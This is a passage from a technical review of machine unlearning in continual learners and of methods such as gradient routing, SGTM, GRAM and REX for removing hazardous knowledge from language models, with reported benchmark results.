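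Özdenizci and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when tasks cannot share any weights. They split Tiny ImageNet into 100 tasks of two classes and gave each task about 1% of a small vision transformer. Average accuracy was 83.75% without sharing and 85.89% with it. Letting each task use 2.5% of the network raised accuracy with sharing to 86.11%. With 40 tasks of five classes, the difference was smaller, with accuracy of 71.19% without sharing and 72.07% with it.

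Isolation can reduce accuracy much more when the separated parts need each other's data. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) divided the training images for a single task into shards and trained a small module for each shard on top of a frozen image network. The system averages the modules' outputs, so deleting a module immediately removes its shard's influence. On the car dataset, one module trained on all the images reached 75.7% accuracy, while the system with 256 isolated shards reached 7.0%. Each shard had only about 32 images, for 196 models of car.

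Dukler and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by letting each module use data from a few other shards and by adding a simple classifier that compares an image with the average image of each class. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 36.2%. The classifier alone raised it to 25.5%, so sharing data added about 11 points. These shards are parts of one task, and isolating whole tasks should reduce accuracy less because each task keeps all of its own examples.

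Isolation reduced accuracy much less on datasets that resemble what the frozen network had already learned. On Caltech-256, a collection of images of everyday objects, accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 84.6% with 256 isolated shards. Dukler and colleagues suggest that the frozen network already contains much of what the shards would otherwise learn from one another. When the frozen network has good features for a task, the task has less need to share with other tasks. But deletion is also less effective, because those features remain and make the task easy to relearn.

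The ban on sharing need not cover every task. Dukler and colleagues represent the permissions as a graph, with an arrow from each shard to every shard whose data its module may use. All the modules can use data that nobody is likely to want deleted, at no extra risk. In a continual learner, every task could likewise reuse the parameters of permanent tasks but not those of other removable tasks. The network would then lose only the transfer from removable tasks.

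The remaining remedy is to let tasks share parameters, then retrain the dependent tasks after a deletion. In PackNet, deleting the first of ten tasks would mean retraining nine, and deleting a task at random would mean retraining 4.5 on average. Retraining the dependent tasks also requires their data, which a continual learner usually no longer has.

The amount of retraining a deletion requires depends strongly on how shards are shared. Suppose each module uses data from $d$ shards chosen at random. About $d$ modules will then have used any given shard, and each must retrain on its own set of $d$ shards, so a deletion means processing roughly $d^2$ shards of data. If the shards instead form closed groups of $d$ that share only with one another, all the affected modules use the same $d$ shards. With $d = 8$, that is 8 shards instead of about 64. Dukler and colleagues chose closed groups for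 this reason.

Özdenizci and colleagues limited the accuracy lost on other tasks by storing a few images from every task, 500 in total for each CIFAR dataset. After a deletion, they spent 50 steps retraining only the erased weights that other tasks had been using. This reduced the average loss from 1.07 to 0.60 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 1.44 to 0.40 on CIFAR-100. The worst-hit task on CIFAR-100 lost 2.17 points instead of 5.31.

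The two-weight example shows a danger in this shortcut. After A's deletion, $a$ has a random value and B's own weight is still $b = 1$. If we now retrain only $a$ on B's data, training looks for the value that satisfies

$$(a + 1)\,x = 3x$$

and arrives at $a = 2$, which is exactly the weight we deleted. To remove A's influence, we would have to leave $a$ out and retrain $b$ until it reached 3.

A large network can repair B in many ways, so it need not return to the old weights. Özdenizci and colleagues checked whether it did and found that the retrained weights differed from their values before the deletion by 0.0019 to 0.0214 on average. But in the example, a weight of 1.9 would also differ from 2 and would still restore nearly all of what A's weight contributed. The dependent tasks also keep their own weights, which were trained while A's were in place. Retraining those from scratch would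 remove A's influence on them too, but would require far more data than a few stored images.

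## What happened when continual learners were built to delete tasks on request?

Several groups have built continual learners that handle requests to delete tasks as routinely as requests to learn them. Some keep each removable task in its own parameters. Others share parameters among all tasks and try to remove a task by editing those parameters. Comparing these learners requires a stricter standard of deletion than low accuracy on the deleted task.

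### What exact unlearning requires

Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, state the standard formally. Write $D$ for all the data a network has learned from, $F$ for the part to delete, $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the deletion procedure. Deletion is exact if, for every choice of $D$ and $F$,

$$U(D, A(D), F) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus F)$$

Here $D \setminus F$ is the data that remain, and the symbol in the middle means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so two networks trained on the same data end up with different weights. In a continual learner, the right-hand side is a never-taught network, which learned the remaining tasks in the same order and never saw the deleted one. After an exact deletion, someone who inspects the weights cannot tell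 whether the network once learned the task.

The definition doesn't require the network to perform well, so a training procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same network satisfies it trivially.

Low accuracy on a deleted task proves little about whether the knowledge is gone, and can even reveal that something was deleted. Suppose a network learned to read digits tilted by 20 degrees and digits tilted by 30 degrees, and then deleted the second task. A network taught only the first task would still read many of the 30-degree digits, because the two tasks are so alike. If the network that deleted the task does no better than guessing on those digits, somebody has evidently trained it to fail.

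Vahedifar and colleagues found a case where accuracy was misleading in the other direction. They deleted individual training images from a CIFAR-100 classifier. A network retrained without those images classified 69.5% of them correctly, close to the 74.9% after deletion by SalUn, an existing unlearning method. But an attack based on the network's confidence in each image could usually tell the two networks apart, scoring 89.45 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. After deletion by the team's own method, the network still classified 95.6% of the images correctly, but the same attack scored only 55.1.

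That second score probably makes the method look better than it is. Based on the two accuracies, an attacker who guessed "trained on this image" whenever the network classified the image correctly would score about 63. So a failed attack, too, is weak evidence of deletion.

### A separate copy for every temporary task

Liu and colleagues' own learner, CLPU-DER++, achieves exact unlearning by keeping removable tasks out of the main network. The user labels each new task as permanent or temporary. The main network learns permanent tasks by DER++, a replay method that stores a few examples of each task together with the outputs the network gave for them. For a temporary task, the learner copies the main network and trains only the copy. The user can later do one of two things with a temporary task:

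- **Delete it.** The learner discards the copy and the task's stored examples.
- **Make it permanent.** The learner trains the main network to imitate the copy's outputs on the stored examples, then discards the copy.

To test whether deletion was exact, Liu and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into five tasks of 20 classes and had the learner delete two of them. They ran the whole sequence five times and also trained five networks that were never taught the deleted tasks. They then measured how much the networks' outputs differed on images from those tasks. If deletion is exact, a network that deleted a task should differ from a never-taught network about as much as never-taught networks differ from each other.

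| Method | Accuracy on retained tasks | Distance among never-taught networks | Distance after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 66.66% | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Learning with selective forgetting | 37.92% | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| CLPU-DER++ | 63.90% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| CLPU-DER++, copies trained from scratch | 61.51% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Separate networks | 63.86% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

DER++ is CLPU-DER++ without isolation. To delete a task, it trained the network to give every answer equal probability on that task's stored examples. Learning with selective forgetting, an older method, trains the network to give wrong answers on the deleted task. After deletion, both methods produced outputs clearly different from those of networks that had never been taught the task, while the outputs of CLPU-DER++ were about as close to them as random variation allows.

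Isolation lowered accuracy by 2.76 percentage points compared with DER++, which left CLPU-DER++ about as accurate as separate networks. On three easier sets of tasks, the gap with DER++ was between 0.4 and 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to merging, because a network that imitates another rarely matches it fully.

In this design, a temporary task starts from everything the main network has learned and scores 2.4 points higher than it would starting from scratch. The main network learns nothing from a temporary task until the user makes that task permanent, after which the task can no longer be deleted exactly. Of the remedies for dependent tasks, this design uses the one that prevents other tasks from using the removable task's weights, and applies it only to temporary tasks.

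Whether deletion is exact also depends on which stored examples the main network replays. As printed, the algorithm replays examples from every task not yet deleted, including temporary ones, which would leak information about temporary tasks into the main network. But the description of merging mentions only permanent tasks, and the measured distances suggest that the working code left temporary examples out.

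The method requires a lot of storage because every temporary task needs a full copy of the network. If the user might delete any task, the method becomes a collection of separate networks.

### Deleting from one shared network

Özdenizci and colleagues designed their method, PALL (privacy-aware lifelong learning), for that harder case, where any task may have to go and all of them must fit into one network. It extends winning subnetworks, in which each task selects some weights by trainable scores and may reuse frozen ones. Learning a task takes four steps:

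1. Give every weight in the network a new random score, and use only the top-scoring share of each layer.
2. Train the scores of all the weights, along with the values of those that no earlier task uses.
3. Store the final selection as the task's mask and freeze the selected weights.
4. Give all unused weights new random values, and store a few of the task's images with the outputs the network gives for them.

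To delete a task, PALL gives new random values to the weights that were trained on its data, then erases its mask and stored images. Some later tasks may have been using those weights. PALL repairs them by retraining only the reset weights that they use, with their own stored examples. For an example with image $x$, correct answer $y$ and stored outputs $z$, the repair minimises

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \beta\, \lVert f(x) - z \rVert^2$$

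where $f(x)$ is the network's current output under the dependent task's mask, $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\beta$ is 0.5. On average, only 1% to 4% of the network's weights needed this repair.

The table gives average accuracy on the remaining tasks after three deletions. Winning subnetworks discarded the masks of deleted tasks but kept the weights, so its accuracy is roughly what the network achieves without real deletion.

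| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALL | 94.34% | 72.35% | 62.14% |
| Winning subnetworks | 94.15% | 73.64% | 63.67% |
| DER++ | 92.04% | 66.84% | 46.50% |
| Separate networks | 95.19% | 73.22% | 61.69% |

PALL stayed within one point of separate networks and needed far less storage. With all its tasks in place, the Tiny ImageNet model took up 34.41 MB, compared with 412.6 MB for twenty separate networks. These figures exclude the stored images, of which Tiny ImageNet had 1,000. Deletion took between one and three seconds. Learning was slow on the convolutional networks, where each pass through CIFAR-10 took about 33 seconds, compared with 3 for a separate network. On a vision transformer, learning was only slightly slower than usual.

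PALL's accuracy fell with frequent deletion. In a sequence of 100 two-class tasks, with each task using 2.5% of the network, its average accuracy was 86.11% after three deletions and 79.77% after fifty. Separate networks stayed at about 87%. The decline was smaller when each task used 1% of the network (from 85.89% to 81.36%) and larger when each used 5% (from 85.80% to 77.96%). Tasks that use more of the network probably overlap more, so each deletion damages more of what other tasks use.

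### Is PALL's deletion exact?

Özdenizci and colleagues adopt the same definition of exact unlearning as Liu and colleagues and state that PALL satisfies it by design. What the design ensures is that, after a deletion, no remaining weight was trained on the deleted task's data. That is a weaker property. Suppose PALL learns task A, then task B, and then deletes A. A never-taught network would have learned B alone. The two can differ in three respects:

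- **B's own weights.** B trained them while some of A's weights were active, so their values are adjusted to A's. In the earlier two-weight example, B's weight stayed at 1 after the deletion, though it would have been 3 without A.
- **B's mask.** B scored all the weights in the network, including A's, and kept those of A's that helped. In a never-taught network, those positions would have held random values, and B would probably have made a different selection.
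- **B's stored outputs.** The network produced them while A's weights were in place, and the repair trains the reset weights to reproduce them.

Task A has some influence on task B even if B's final mask contains none of A's weights. A's weights were frozen while B was trained, and B may have used some of them for part of that training.

The repair loses little accuracy without the stored outputs. When Özdenizci and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0, so that the repair used only images and correct answers, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 71.98%, compared with 72.35% with the stored outputs. On CIFAR-10, each deletion then lowered accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 1.98 points instead of 0.60. Removing the influence on B's weights and mask would mean learning B again from its stored images alone. When Özdenizci and colleagues tried an extreme version of this, resetting the entire network after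 each deletion and retraining it on the stored images of the remaining tasks, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 34.50%.

PALL's deletion is exact when the deleted task was the last one learned, because nothing else has adapted to it by then.

An observer could more plausibly detect that the network had once learned something else, which Liu and colleagues also count as a breach of privacy, than reconstruct A's images from what remains. Nothing here shows that such reconstruction is possible. Liu and colleagues' comparison with networks that were never taught the deleted task would be a good test for detection. Özdenizci and colleagues instead report the average difference between the repaired weights and their old values, which doesn't cover B's other weights or its mask.

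### Putting the deleted knowledge into storage

Deletion may also need to be reversible, for example if a copyright dispute ends and the material can be used again. In *Learning with Recoverable Forgetting*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2022) move the knowledge of chosen classes from a trained network into a small deposit module that can be reattached later.

Their method divides the original network into early and late layers. The late layers stay fixed. One copy of the early layers becomes part of the network that remains in use. A second copy, pruned to about 20% of the original network's parameters, becomes the deposit module. The method then trains both copies, using only images from the classes to be removed:

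- The remaining network learns to give random answers for those images. It also learns to respond to them with different internal patterns from the original's, so that nobody can recover the knowledge by training another network to imitate it. A further term preserves its outputs for the other classes.
- The deposit module learns to supply the original network's outputs for the removed classes when connected to the fixed late layers.

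To restore the knowledge, one runs both the module and the remaining network, using the module's outputs for the removed classes and the network's outputs for all others. This requires no data or further training.

The remaining network does not meet the standard of exact unlearning, and Ye and colleagues do not intend it to. They want to remove only what is specific to the deleted images and keep the general knowledge the network gained from them. The late layers, which were trained on those images, do not change. A network also has to be trained to give random answers on the deleted classes, so those answers can reveal the deletion.

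Whoever holds the separate module can easily restore the knowledge. But moving knowledge into a module doesn't show that the original network has lost it. Whether it has depends entirely on how well the training on random answers worked, and trying to retrain the remaining network would be a more direct test.

### Tasks that return during later learning

A deleted task can also come back while the network learns something new. Adhikari and Kumaravelu tracked accuracy on one task through a long sequence of learning and deletion on Tiny ImageNet. They combined six conventional unlearning methods with DER++ so that each had stored examples to use. Deleting other tasks repeatedly lowered accuracy on the tracked task, and learning new tasks partly restored it because the tracked task's images were still among the stored examples.

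Adhikari and Kumaravelu then deleted the task itself and removed its images from storage. Accuracy on the deleted task rose again during a run of new tasks at the end of the sequence, under every method except SCRUB, which had already ruined the whole network. They attribute the recovery to new tasks that resembled the deleted one. The new training probably improved features that the deleted task's output layer could still use.

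The summary score for this effect, called relapse, is harder to interpret. It is the absolute difference between a task's accuracy just after deletion and at the end of the sequence, so a further fall counts as much as a recovery. On CIFAR-100, the unlearning method BadTeacher had an average relapse of 23.57 points, but its deleted tasks ended with an average accuracy of only 14.57%. A task's accuracy can't rise by more than its final value, so much of that score must come from tasks that kept declining after their deletion. SalUn had a relapse of 9.23, and its deleted tasks ended at 44.89%, where guessing would give 10%, so most of that accuracy was still there just after deletion. The curve for the single task is better evidence that deleted tasks return.

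Adhikari and Kumaravelu's own method, UnCLe, avoids training the tasks in one shared classifier. A second network, called a hypernetwork, produces all the parameters of an image classifier from a short list of numbers that represents the task. To learn a new task, the method trains the hypernetwork and the new task's list, with a penalty on any change in the parameters generated for earlier tasks. To delete a task, it trains the hypernetwork to produce noise from that task's list, which requires no images at all. If $H$ is the hypernetwork, $e$ the deleted task's list and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are random samples of noise, this training minimises

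$$\frac{\gamma}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert H(e) - z_i \rVert^2 + R$$

where $R$ is the penalty for changing the remaining tasks' parameters and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two.

Accuracy on deleted tasks ended within 0.04 points of 10%, the level of guessing, on all four sets of tasks, and accuracy on the remaining tasks hardly changed when another was deleted. On Tiny ImageNet, UnCLe averaged 55.24% on the remaining tasks, against 54.90% for separate networks. Deletion helped later learning, since a version that never deleted anything averaged 50.47%. UnCLe's relapse was low on CIFAR-100, at 0.51 points, but reached 8.70 on scrambled MNIST digits, higher than for three of the conventional methods. Deleted tasks ended at 10% there too, so the relapse score cannot reflect a lasting recovery above guessing.

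The equation suggests why the result is a nearly constant 10%. The noise is centred on zero, so zero has the smallest average squared distance from it. Training therefore pushes the deleted classifier's parameters towards zero, where the classifier gives almost the same answer to every image. An untrained hypernetwork would instead generate ordinary random starting values, so the deletion is detectable.

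Adhikari and Kumaravelu also tried a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether particular images were in the training data. It scored 50%, no better than guessing, but it would do the same against any classifier that gives every image the same answer, whatever remained in the hypernetwork. An attacker with the hypernetwork's weights, which all tasks share, could search for another list of numbers that produces a working classifier. That would be a much harder test than measuring accuracy with the original list.

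### Sorting weights by what they serve

The learners described so far choose where to store a task before or while they learn it. Learning with Unlearning, a method by Vahedifar and colleagues, instead identifies the weights that the unwanted data depend on after a deletion request arrives. It calculates each weight's Fisher score (the average squared gradient) separately on the data to keep and the data to delete. It then divides each score by a cut-off, so a value above 1 means the weight ranks high for that data.

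Write $k$ for a weight's result on the data to keep and $d$ for its result on the data to delete. The weight belongs to one side only if its result there is above 1 and also more than $m$ times the other result. With $m = 2$, for example:

| $k$ | $d$ | Zone | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Keep | Freeze |
| 0.5 | 4 | Delete | Reset to a random value and free for new tasks |
| 3 | 2 | Contested | Change so as to damage only the unwanted knowledge |
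| 0.4 | 0.3 | Spare | Train on new tasks |

A score computed only from the unwanted data could not distinguish weights that serve only that data from weights that also serve data worth keeping, because it would be high for both. Dividing the important weights into just two groups, one to freeze and one to reset, would not work well either, because freezing the shared weights would preserve the unwanted knowledge and resetting them would damage the knowledge worth keeping.

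For the contested weights, the method finds the direction that would raise the error on the unwanted data, $g_d$, and removes the part of it that would affect the data to keep. If $g_k$ is the gradient for the data to keep, the weights move along

$$u = g_d - \frac{g_d \cdot g_k}{\lVert g_k \rVert^2}\, g_k$$

With $g_d = (3, 1)$ and $g_k = (1, 0)$, this gives $u = (0, 1)$. Only the second weight moves, because the retained data are sensitive to the first. The protection is exact only for very small steps, so the method limits how far the contested weights can move in total.

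After the last task, the delete zone held 0.06% of the weights on each of three benchmarks, and about 90% of the weights were spare. Almost all the unwanted knowledge was in weights that also served something else. The zone sizes depend partly on the chosen cut-offs and on $m$, and Fisher scores can miss weights that matter. Still, the result suggests that a network trained without isolation is unlikely to contain a separate set of weights that one could remove afterwards to delete a task.

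The method performed worst when what it had to delete overlapped most with what it had to keep. Vahedifar and colleagues used it to delete a subclass from CIFAR-100, one kind of object within a broader class that the network had to keep. The network still classified 50.0% of the subclass's images correctly, compared with 23.3% for a network retrained without them. They found that the delete zone was nearly empty, because a subclass relies on nearly the same weights as the class it belongs to. They also tested touch data they had recorded from twenty people operating a robot remotely. On those data, the per-example attack could distinguish every method's network from a retrained one, because each person's movements were so distinctive that the remaining data contained nothing similar.

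Deletion with this method is not exact, even when it works well. The method repairs the network by training it to imitate the network from before the deletion, with the deleted classes masked out. Vahedifar and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier network's relative scores for the remaining classes still reflect the deleted data. The repair also requires a small sample of the retained data, and the user has to supply the data to delete.

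The method allows some forgetting of old tasks as it learns new ones because it trains shared weights. With task labels, its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 85.42%, close to the best method's 86.97%, and its accuracy on old tasks fell by 5.88 points. Without task labels, its average accuracy was 33.22%, and its accuracy on old tasks fell by 52.35 points.

### What can be proved about deletion from shared weights?

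Exact unlearning is an all-or-nothing standard, and a network whose tasks share all their weights can rarely meet it without retraining. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, prove results for a weaker standard, certified unlearning. It requires that for every set $O$ of possible networks,

$$P(\text{network after deletion} \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{never-taught network} \in O) + \delta$$

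and that the same holds with the two networks exchanged. Both networks have random noise added to their weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier for one than for the other. Setting both numbers to zero gives back exact unlearning, applied to the noisy networks.

Their theorems cover a simple penalty method. While learning each task, it minimises the task's loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $w_{\text{old}}$ is their value after the previous task. This is elastic weight consolidation with the same stiffness for every spring. Under certain assumptions about the loss, Hu and colleagues prove that the distance between the current weights and those of a never-taught network is at most

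$$\frac{G}{\lambda} \sum_{s} \rho^{\,n_s}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}$$

The sum runs over the deleted tasks, and $n_s$ is the number of retained tasks that the network has learned since task $s$. $G$ is an upper limit on the steepness of the loss, and $\mu$ is a lower limit on its curvature. If $\mu$ is positive, $\rho$ is below 1 and the influence of a deleted task fades as the network learns others. With $\lambda = \mu = 1$, five more tasks reduce the bound to about 3% of its initial value. Raising $\lambda$ to 9 means they reduce it only to about 59%. The dilemma in the title is that a larger $\lambda$ preserves old tasks better but also prolongs the influence of deleted ones.

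The simplest certified method keeps the network's weights unchanged and publishes a copy with enough noise added to hide the deleted task's remaining influence. It needs no stored data and works best for tasks learned long ago. The unpublished network still contains traces of the deleted task, but Hu and colleagues also give a version whose guarantee covers that network.

A more accurate method records how much each task changed the weights and information about the curvature of that task's loss. When a deletion request arrives, the method estimates how that change carried through later training and subtracts the result. Hu and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-100 split into 30 tasks. The distances below are measured from a network retrained without the deleted tasks, before adding noise.

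| Method | Distance | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 951 s | 932 MB |
| Correction, detailed curvature | 0.0087 | 269 s | 5,679 MB |
| Correction, one curvature value per weight | 0.0094 | 284 s | 1,130 MB |
| Noise only | 0.0835 | 261 s | 974 MB |

The order of the requests mattered here too. The proven bound is smaller when each request concerns only tasks learned since the previous request. In a test with detailed curvature, deleting the same tasks out of order roughly doubled the final error.

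These guarantees depend on the assumptions about the loss. If $\mu$ is negative, as it can be for deep networks, $\rho$ is above 1 and the bound grows with every new task. The experiment was also a fairly easy test, because Hu and colleagues started from a pretrained image network and trained only three layers on top of it, with about 420,000 parameters.

The theorems do not apply to parameter isolation, where deleted knowledge does not tend to fade in the same way. Later training can overwrite an old task's influence only by changing the weights that hold it, and isolation methods freeze those weights.

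## Which lessons carry over to removing hazardous knowledge from language models?

A continual learner can delete a task cleanly when the task has known boundaries and no other task depends on it. Hazardous knowledge in a language model normally meets neither condition. The two problems differ in four ways:

| | Continual learning | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One task after another | One mixed corpus |
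| Boundaries | Each example belongs to a known task | Hazardous facts appear among harmless science |
| Label at the time of use | Usually given | None |
| User | Wants the tasks to work | May retrain the model to recover deleted knowledge |

One advantage of the mixed corpus is that all the data is available throughout training, so a developer can train the harmless part of the model to work without the hazardous part. A continual learner can't do this for tasks that haven't arrived yet. But a developer can't apply PackNet directly to a mixed corpus. Cloud and colleagues point out that the developer would first have to filter and order the training data, or the model would learn the hazardous material in unknown places.

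Filtering the data is hard. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that found 98% of the hazardous biology documents in a corpus, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

A missing task label is less of a problem here than in continual learning, because the developer can delete the parameters that hold hazardous knowledge before release and use the rest for every input. However, anyone who can download the model can retrain it, which makes users a bigger concern than they are in continual learning.

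### Gradient routing

Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. Training normally sends an error signal backwards from the output to every weight. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a chosen number at each connection, and the numbers can differ from one example to the next. If unit $v$ feeds several units $u$, its gradient becomes

$$g_v = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}\, g_u$$

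Here $g_u$ is the gradient already calculated for unit $u$, and $\partial u/\partial v$ is how strongly $u$ responds to $v$. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks the signal along that connection. Suppose $v$ feeds two units with gradients of 2 and 3, and both derivatives are 1. Ordinary training gives $v$ a gradient of 5, and blocking the second connection reduces this to 2. The masks affect only the backward signal, so the model's output stays the same.

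To make knowledge removable, Cloud and colleagues train a model from scratch in three steps:

1. Add extra units to some of the layers.
2. On chosen words in the target text, let the extra units learn normally, but slow, stop or even reverse learning in the original units of those layers. Train normally on everything else.
3. Delete the extra units, then fine-tune briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

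The repair is necessary because harmless text also uses the extra units during training, so the rest of the model can come to depend on them.

### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method that Shilov and colleagues used in their biology experiment, prevents most of this dependence. It divides the training text into three groups and treats each differently:

| Training text | Parameters the model uses | Parameters that training updates |
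|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as other | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

SGTM also blocks learning more completely than the original form of gradient routing, which masked the gradients of units' outputs. This masking left some of the weights leading out of a masked unit free to change and disturbed the gradients of the layers below. SGTM instead calculates all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero.

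Hard attention to the task (HAT) keeps new data from overwriting weights learned on earlier tasks, whereas SGTM protects the general weights from target data. SGTM also trains the general weights to work without the removable ones, so the result is much the same as learning the removable task last, but the data don't have to arrive in that order.

Unlabelled text could be a serious gap because it can update every parameter, and it made up 90% of the non-biology text in the biology experiment. Cloud and colleagues suggest that a process they call absorption limits the harm. Once the reserved units have learned useful features from labelled examples, they also help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the general parameters to correct. Shilov and colleagues found supporting evidence in a model trained to isolate Spanish. When they fed it Spanish text without any masking,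 the gradients relative to weight size were much larger in the reserved parameters than in the general ones.

Researchers in this field have noticed its resemblance to continual learning but do not present continual learning as their main source. Cloud and colleagues describe PackNet as alternating between pruning and gradient routing, because it sends each new task's gradients only to the weights that pruning has freed. The main difference they see is that a person chooses where gradient routing stores knowledge, while PackNet's algorithm makes that choice. Roland and colleagues cite all four founding methods but set them aside because all of their own training data is available at once. Shilov and colleagues instead relate SGTM to mixture-of-experts models and adapters.

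### How did routing compare with filtering?

The obvious alternative to routing is to filter the target text out before training. With perfect labels, filtering produces a model that was never taught the material, so routing is worth the extra effort only if it offers something filtering doesn't.

Cloud and colleagues first compared gradient routing with filtering on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They aimed to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When all of these target stories were labelled, filtering best withstood retraining on 64 of them. Gradient routing was about as easy to reverse as RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, once the researchers accounted for the general damage gradient routing did to the model. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat filtering both before and after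 retraining. However, it performed worse on the other stories, and its performance fell further as more text was routed.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks past the masks. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for removal, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With filtering, by comparison, the model learns from all the text the filter misses. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

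The 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model was a more realistic test, because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. Shilov and colleagues converted each loss into a compute penalty, where 99% means that an ordinary model reaches the same loss after 1% of its training.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
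| Filtering out biology | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and the related fields | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models did better on general topics because they used the computing they saved to train on more general text. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of related fields than the strict filter. SGTM's resistance to relearning may look a little better than it is, because a model that is weaker overall also relearns more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with partly trained filtered models that matched it on general topics, it relearned biology about as fast as the model filtered only for biology.

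Roland and colleagues tested a related method, GRAM, on larger models and more dangerous subjects. GRAM gives each field its own small module beside a shared core. Text from a field always updates that field's module and sometimes updates the core. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, GRAM roughly matched models trained separately on filtered data, both on general text and on the kept and removed fields. Training five filtered models would have taken five times as much compute.

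A simpler method also succeeded. It trained the core on filtered text, froze it, and then trained a LoRA adapter for each field. This is essentially parameter isolation from continual learning, with every removable task learned after the core and independently of the others. Its success is the most direct evidence that parameter isolation works in language models if the labels are good.

GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering and LoRA when the researchers withheld half of the labels in a test with 400 million parameters. They scored each model by its compute ratio, the share of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss, so a lower figure on removed fields means better removal. GRAM scored 0.60 on those fields, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85 because they have to treat unlabelled text as harmless, so the core learns from it. On general text, GRAM did slightly worse than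 filtering, with a ratio of 0.96 against 0.99.

Roland and colleagues then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and its performance on the removed field fell further behind an ordinary model's as size increased. The two largest sizes had only one run each. The researchers add in their blog post that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

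### Moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM have to be applied during a model's initial training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to relocate hazardous knowledge within models that had already learned it. They used three large mixture-of-experts models, including a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 26 billion. Each layer of these models contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them.

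Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts that are active more often on hazardous text than on general text. During further training, hazardous text can update only the new experts, and general text can use and update only the original ones. Both kinds of text train the router, with extra penalties that push it to send hazardous text to the new experts. Jin and colleagues then delete the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to clean up the hazardous knowledge that remains.

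The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge where guessing scores 25%. Fine-tuning means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
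| The same RMU on the original model | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, which are then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU on the original model, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Deleting the new experts lowered accuracy by only 9 to 20 points, and RMU accounted for the rest of the drop. Reattaching the experts to the cleaned Qwen model raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they do hold the knowledge, but much of it was also still in the original parameters.

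Jin and colleagues emphasise the result of 42.8% after fine-tuning, which shows that a developer can train the complete model and then release a safer version. An outside user would not have the hazardous experts, so the row without them is closer to that user's situation. In that row, the Qwen model recovered to 63.0%. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so most of the recovered knowledge had probably been in the model all along. Fine-tuning on biology might recover more. REX still resisted recovery better than RMU alone, and it did better on cybersecurity, where all three models scored about 36% after fine-tuning without the new experts.

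*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports gradient routing experiments on models of similar size, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. These experiments train adapters on a frozen model and target unwanted behaviours, so they don't show whether the method can remove hazardous knowledge at that size.

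### Five lessons from continual learning

| Lesson | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|
| Masked updates confine learning | Supported, if masking begins before the model learns the material |
| Reuse creates dependence | Supported |
| Fixed reserves must be sized in advance | Largely untested |
| Coarse divisions cost accuracy | Supported for subjects, contradicted for parts of the network |
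| Shared features make relearning cheaper | Weakly supported |

Masking updates can confine most of what a model learns, as the small leakage in SGTM shows, but it doesn't move what the model already knows. When Jin and colleagues used only REX's gradient masks on Intern-S2, the model still scored 68.4% on hazardous biology after deletion.

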